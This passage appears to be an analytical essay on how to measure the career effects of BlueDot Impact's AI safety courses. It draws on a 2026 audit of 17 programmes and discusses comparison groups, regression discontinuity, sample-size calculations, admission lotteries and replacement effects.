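There is still no comparison of the careers of people who took a BlueDot course with those of similar people who did not, though this would reveal the most about how the courses affect careers. An outside evaluator pointed out this gap in a 2026 audit, and several proposals for filling it came up in the comments.

### The 2026 audit

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, posted the audit on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 17 programmes ranged from BlueDot's part-time courses to full-time research fellowships. Thomas-Walters used AI to find each programme's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

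| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters cited BlueDot's unexplained 25% placement figure as an example of a wider pattern of better-funded programmes sharing less information. The pattern is weak, because MATS is among both the best-funded and the most open programmes, but BlueDot does fit it.

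Career outcomes reported without a response rate can be misleading. The job-training charity Generation reports in *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* that its placement rate fell slightly when it began counting graduates it had lost touch with. BlueDot has not said how it counts such people.

In 2022, the year of its best-documented cohort, BlueDot Impact accepted 76% of its 450 applicants and turned down only 108. This doesn't fit Thomas-Walters's claim in the audit that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants, which gives each of them a ready-made comparison group. The claim is closer to the truth for BlueDot's more selective recent courses.

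BlueDot has also looked at a few rejected applicants, though not in a way that would change the audit's count. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) describes checking on some of them a few months later, whose LinkedIn profiles suggested they were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded. Jones was looking for mistakes in BlueDot's selection and did not say how many people he checked, so no rate can be calculated. His check does show that some people BlueDot turned away kept pursuing AI safety without the course.

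The audit prompted the bootcamp organiser ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, and to say it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. BlueDot does not appear to have replied. One commenter, who judged the programmes by the standards of global health charities, found the BlueDot example "almost hard to believe". The commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now, which would cost $5,400 for the 108 people from 2022.

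### Other explanations for the rise

The share of the 2022 cohort working on AI safety rose by about 31 percentage points in two years, but the course is only one possible reason. Most of those who entered the field already wanted to when they applied. Thomas-Walters noticed the same problem at MATS, where 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated might well have entered the field without these programs.

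The field also grew after ChatGPT's release, and some of the cohort would have finished degrees in the meantime and looked for work anyway.

Many will have gone on to other programmes too. MATS recommends that applicants first complete BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course, and many of its applicants have done so. If someone takes the course, spends months at MATS and then joins a laboratory, both organisations can count the same job. The person may have needed the course to get into MATS, or might have been accepted without it.

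People in a comparison group would have lived through the same two years without taking the course. Suppose BlueDot looked up the 108 people it turned down and found that the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 25% (invented figures). Then 20 of the 31 percentage points could easily have happened without the course, and the course and any remaining differences between the groups would explain the other 11 or so.

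Jamie Bernardi, BlueDot's co-founder, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, "so you'll never know the counterfactual" of which steps they took because of it. He advised course designers to measure something narrower, such as how many participants complete a project that builds towards a career.

Bernardi is right that nobody can find out what a particular graduate would have done if BlueDot had rejected them. But a donor mostly needs to know the average effect, and his argument is weaker on that question. Rejected applicants were also interested in AI safety, so comparing them with accepted applicants removes much of the difference that worried him. The two groups still differ in whatever led BlueDot to prefer one to the other.

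### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed dealing with that remaining difference through regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, both of which choose among applicants much as these programmes do. For a BlueDot course it would work like this:

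1. Take the scores that staff gave applicants at the time, and the score needed for a place.
2. Choose an outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
3. Look up that outcome for accepted and rejected applicants in the same way.
4. Plot the outcome against the score and fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it.
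5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

In an invented example, applicants need 60 points out of 100 to be accepted. Among rejected applicants, the share who enter the field rises steadily with their score, reaching 20% at the cutoff. Among accepted applicants, the share starts at 27%. Stronger applicants do better on both sides of the cutoff, but ability cannot explain a sudden jump between 59 and 60 points, so the estimated effect of an offer is the difference of 7 percentage points. In general, the effect is the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average outcome just below it.

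This is the effect of being offered a place, which some people don't use. Jones reports that 17% of participants dropped out of the March 2024 round. If dropouts gained nothing, a 7-point effect of an offer would mean an effect of about 8.4 points on those who stayed.

The method relies on applicants near the cutoff being similar, which seems plausible here. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. BlueDot's own ratings of applicants predicted little about how they did in the March 2024 course. Of the applicants it rated "strong yes", 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of other participants, and 28% were highly engaged, against 30%. The ratings did have some predictive value, since facilitators identified 11% of the "strong yes" group as promising, against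 5% of the others.

However, the method would not suit BlueDot's admissions process well. Staff scored each applicant on several measures, then used the scores and their own judgement to give one of five ratings from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted applicants with the top two ratings and some of those rated "neutral". Five ratings are too few to fit a line through, and BlueDot had no single score above which everyone got in. It also changed the application form partway through the round.

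A simpler study would compare the "neutral" applicants who got a place with those who did not. The number of facilitators limited places, so BlueDot presumably rejected some people it would otherwise have accepted. The accepted group would still be somewhat stronger, because staff reviewed the applications again before choosing and tended to favour professionals. An evaluator could at least check whether the two groups had similar experience and plans when they applied.

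Rejected applicants may also have studied the free curriculum alone or in a local group, and some will have applied again and been accepted. If half of the comparison group studied the same material, the study would underestimate its value, though it would still measure what a place on BlueDot's course added.

A programme that runs such a study itself could choose to publish the result only if it is favourable. A sensible remedy from the discussion under the audit is to publish the definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the data, and to have someone classify the careers without knowing who took the course. Past applicants supplied their data for an admissions decision, so BlueDot would also need their consent or a documented legal basis for using it.

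### How many people it would take

The 2022 cohort is probably too small to settle the question. By convention, a study is large enough if it has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is then roughly

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and p is the overall share of people who enter the field. The table uses p = 33%, close to the 36% BlueDot found in the 2022 cohort. (These are calculations made here, not by BlueDot or Thomas-Walters.)

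| People offered a place | People not offered a place | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 108 | 18 points |
| 342 | 108 | 14 to 15 points |
| 500 | 500 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 points |

The course may have changed the direction of 20 of the 342 people, or 6%. If that was the whole effect, a study of the 2022 applicants would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. To detect it reliably, BlueDot would need around 1,000 people in each group. These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. A regression discontinuity study usually needs several times as many people because it relies mostly on those near the cutoff.

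But 6 points may be too low, because it assumes that all 85 people who already wanted to enter the field would have done so by early 2024 without the course. If a third of them would still have been looking for a job, the effect would be about 14 points, which a comparison of accepted and rejected 2022 applicants might just detect. Even an inconclusive result would be useful, because its margin of error would be about 10 points either way. If the rejected applicants had done nearly as well as the accepted ones, readers could rule out anything like the full 31-point rise as the effect of the course.

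BlueDot's later intake looks large enough for a better study, one that compares borderline applicants it accepted with those it rejected. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024, and "neutral" applicants made up 25% of participants in that year's March alignment course. If that share held across all its courses, BlueDot accepted about 875 borderline applicants that year. It has not published how many it rejected, but two years of admissions might well provide 1,000 in each group.

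### A lottery for places

Admitting applicants by lottery would give more convincing evidence than any study of past admissions, because chance alone would decide who got a place. A commenter suggested that MATS try this for one round. Others thought it unfair that the best applicant might lose a place to bad luck. One proposed, as a compromise, that a programme explain the rules in advance and draw lots only among applicants it cannot confidently rank.

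Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that MATS mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and would not accept people picked at random. This is a serious problem for MATS but a much smaller one for BlueDot, which puts students into discussion groups with a facilitator and has already assigned feedback at random.

BlueDot could also create a comparison group without rejecting anyone. It launches courses every month, so it could accept 2,000 suitable people and draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in six months. Comparing the two groups just before the second one begins would show how much the course raises the share of people who find relevant jobs within about six months, the period BlueDot uses in its advertising. However, some people would lose interest while waiting, and the study could not show effects over several years.

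Other small education charities have managed something similar. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students attend university in Germany, has early results from a randomised trial. It also ran a survey in September 2025, which 89% of its students answered.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

Even a perfect lottery would measure only what happened to the applicants. If a graduate gets a job because of the course, but the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the course has changed who does the work without adding to it, an effect called replacement. Suppose 20 people entered the field because of a course, and employers could have filled half of those jobs equally well without them. The course would then have added about ten people's worth of work. It would have added more if the people they displaced took other useful jobs in the field, or if some of the 20 created new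 jobs by founding organisations.

How likely a BlueDot graduate is to displace a similar candidate depends on the job. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about as many as work full-time in the field. Senior researchers who can supervise them are scarce, as are experienced operations managers and grantmakers. A graduate who becomes a junior researcher is therefore more likely to displace someone similar than one who leaves a senior job in business to run an organisation's operations.

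The number of applicants for a job is a poor guide to this. Żurek reports that many general management and support roles attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Asking employers directly would be more informative. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if that person had not applied. Managers may be reluctant to admit that their new colleague was easy to replace, but they know far more about the alternatives than the graduate does. Some are also willing to be interviewed. MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

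### Replies to the audit

Several people who work on these programmes thought the audit defined their benefits too narrowly. Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, not to find people who would never have entered. Thomas-Walters replied that the time participants take to get a first job is easy to observe and could be compared with the time taken by applicants who just missed a place. This answer also works well for BlueDot, which believes it accelerated most of the 2022 entrants. Checking participants and rejected applicants after 6, 18 and 36 months would help separate acceleration from changes of direction, because the rejected applicants would gradually catch up if the course had only sped people up.

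Another commenter pointed out that programmes save employers the work of finding good candidates, so part of what looks like a selection effect is a service. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Since BlueDot Impact scouts for employers, this service could be part of its value. A comparison with rejected applicants would measure the jobs people got through BlueDot's introductions, but not the time employers saved.

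Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, BlueDot's main known backer may have much better evidence than the public does. However, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's capacity-building team, describes that case as resting on first-principles arguments, surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk. People already in the field can explain what helped them, but they can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

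Participants can also rate a programme favourably when it isn't working. A guest article on NextBillion describes an advice service for farmers that ran a satisfaction survey alongside a randomised trial in 2024. More farmers were "promoters" of the service than "detractors", but the trial found that the service had failed in its main aim of teaching them good agricultural practices.

The hardest objection to answer is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who had worked with ML4Good said that its bootcamps are mostly run for the best three participants out of 15, and that comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would reveal nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to borderline ones. That is plausible, but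 getting an outstanding researcher started a year earlier could be worth more than recruiting an average one.

BlueDot's records suggest the objection is somewhat weaker for its courses, because its ratings did not reliably identify the best people in advance. One in five of the participants Jones counted as strong had been rated "neutral". That share probably understates the number of good people near the cutoff, since Jones counted everyone rated "strong yes" as strong, whatever they did on the course. A study of borderline applicants would therefore include some very good ones, though perhaps not the rare person who matters most.

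Finally, Kidd argued that AGI may be only a few years away, so a programme should not weaken a cohort for an experiment or wait 18 months for the results. Thomas-Walters thought this was a reason to study past applicants, which disrupts nothing. For the 2022 course, those 18 months have already passed. BlueDot searched for 342 people in 2024, and including the other 108 would have added about a third to the work. At 15 minutes each, one person could search for all 108 in less than a week.
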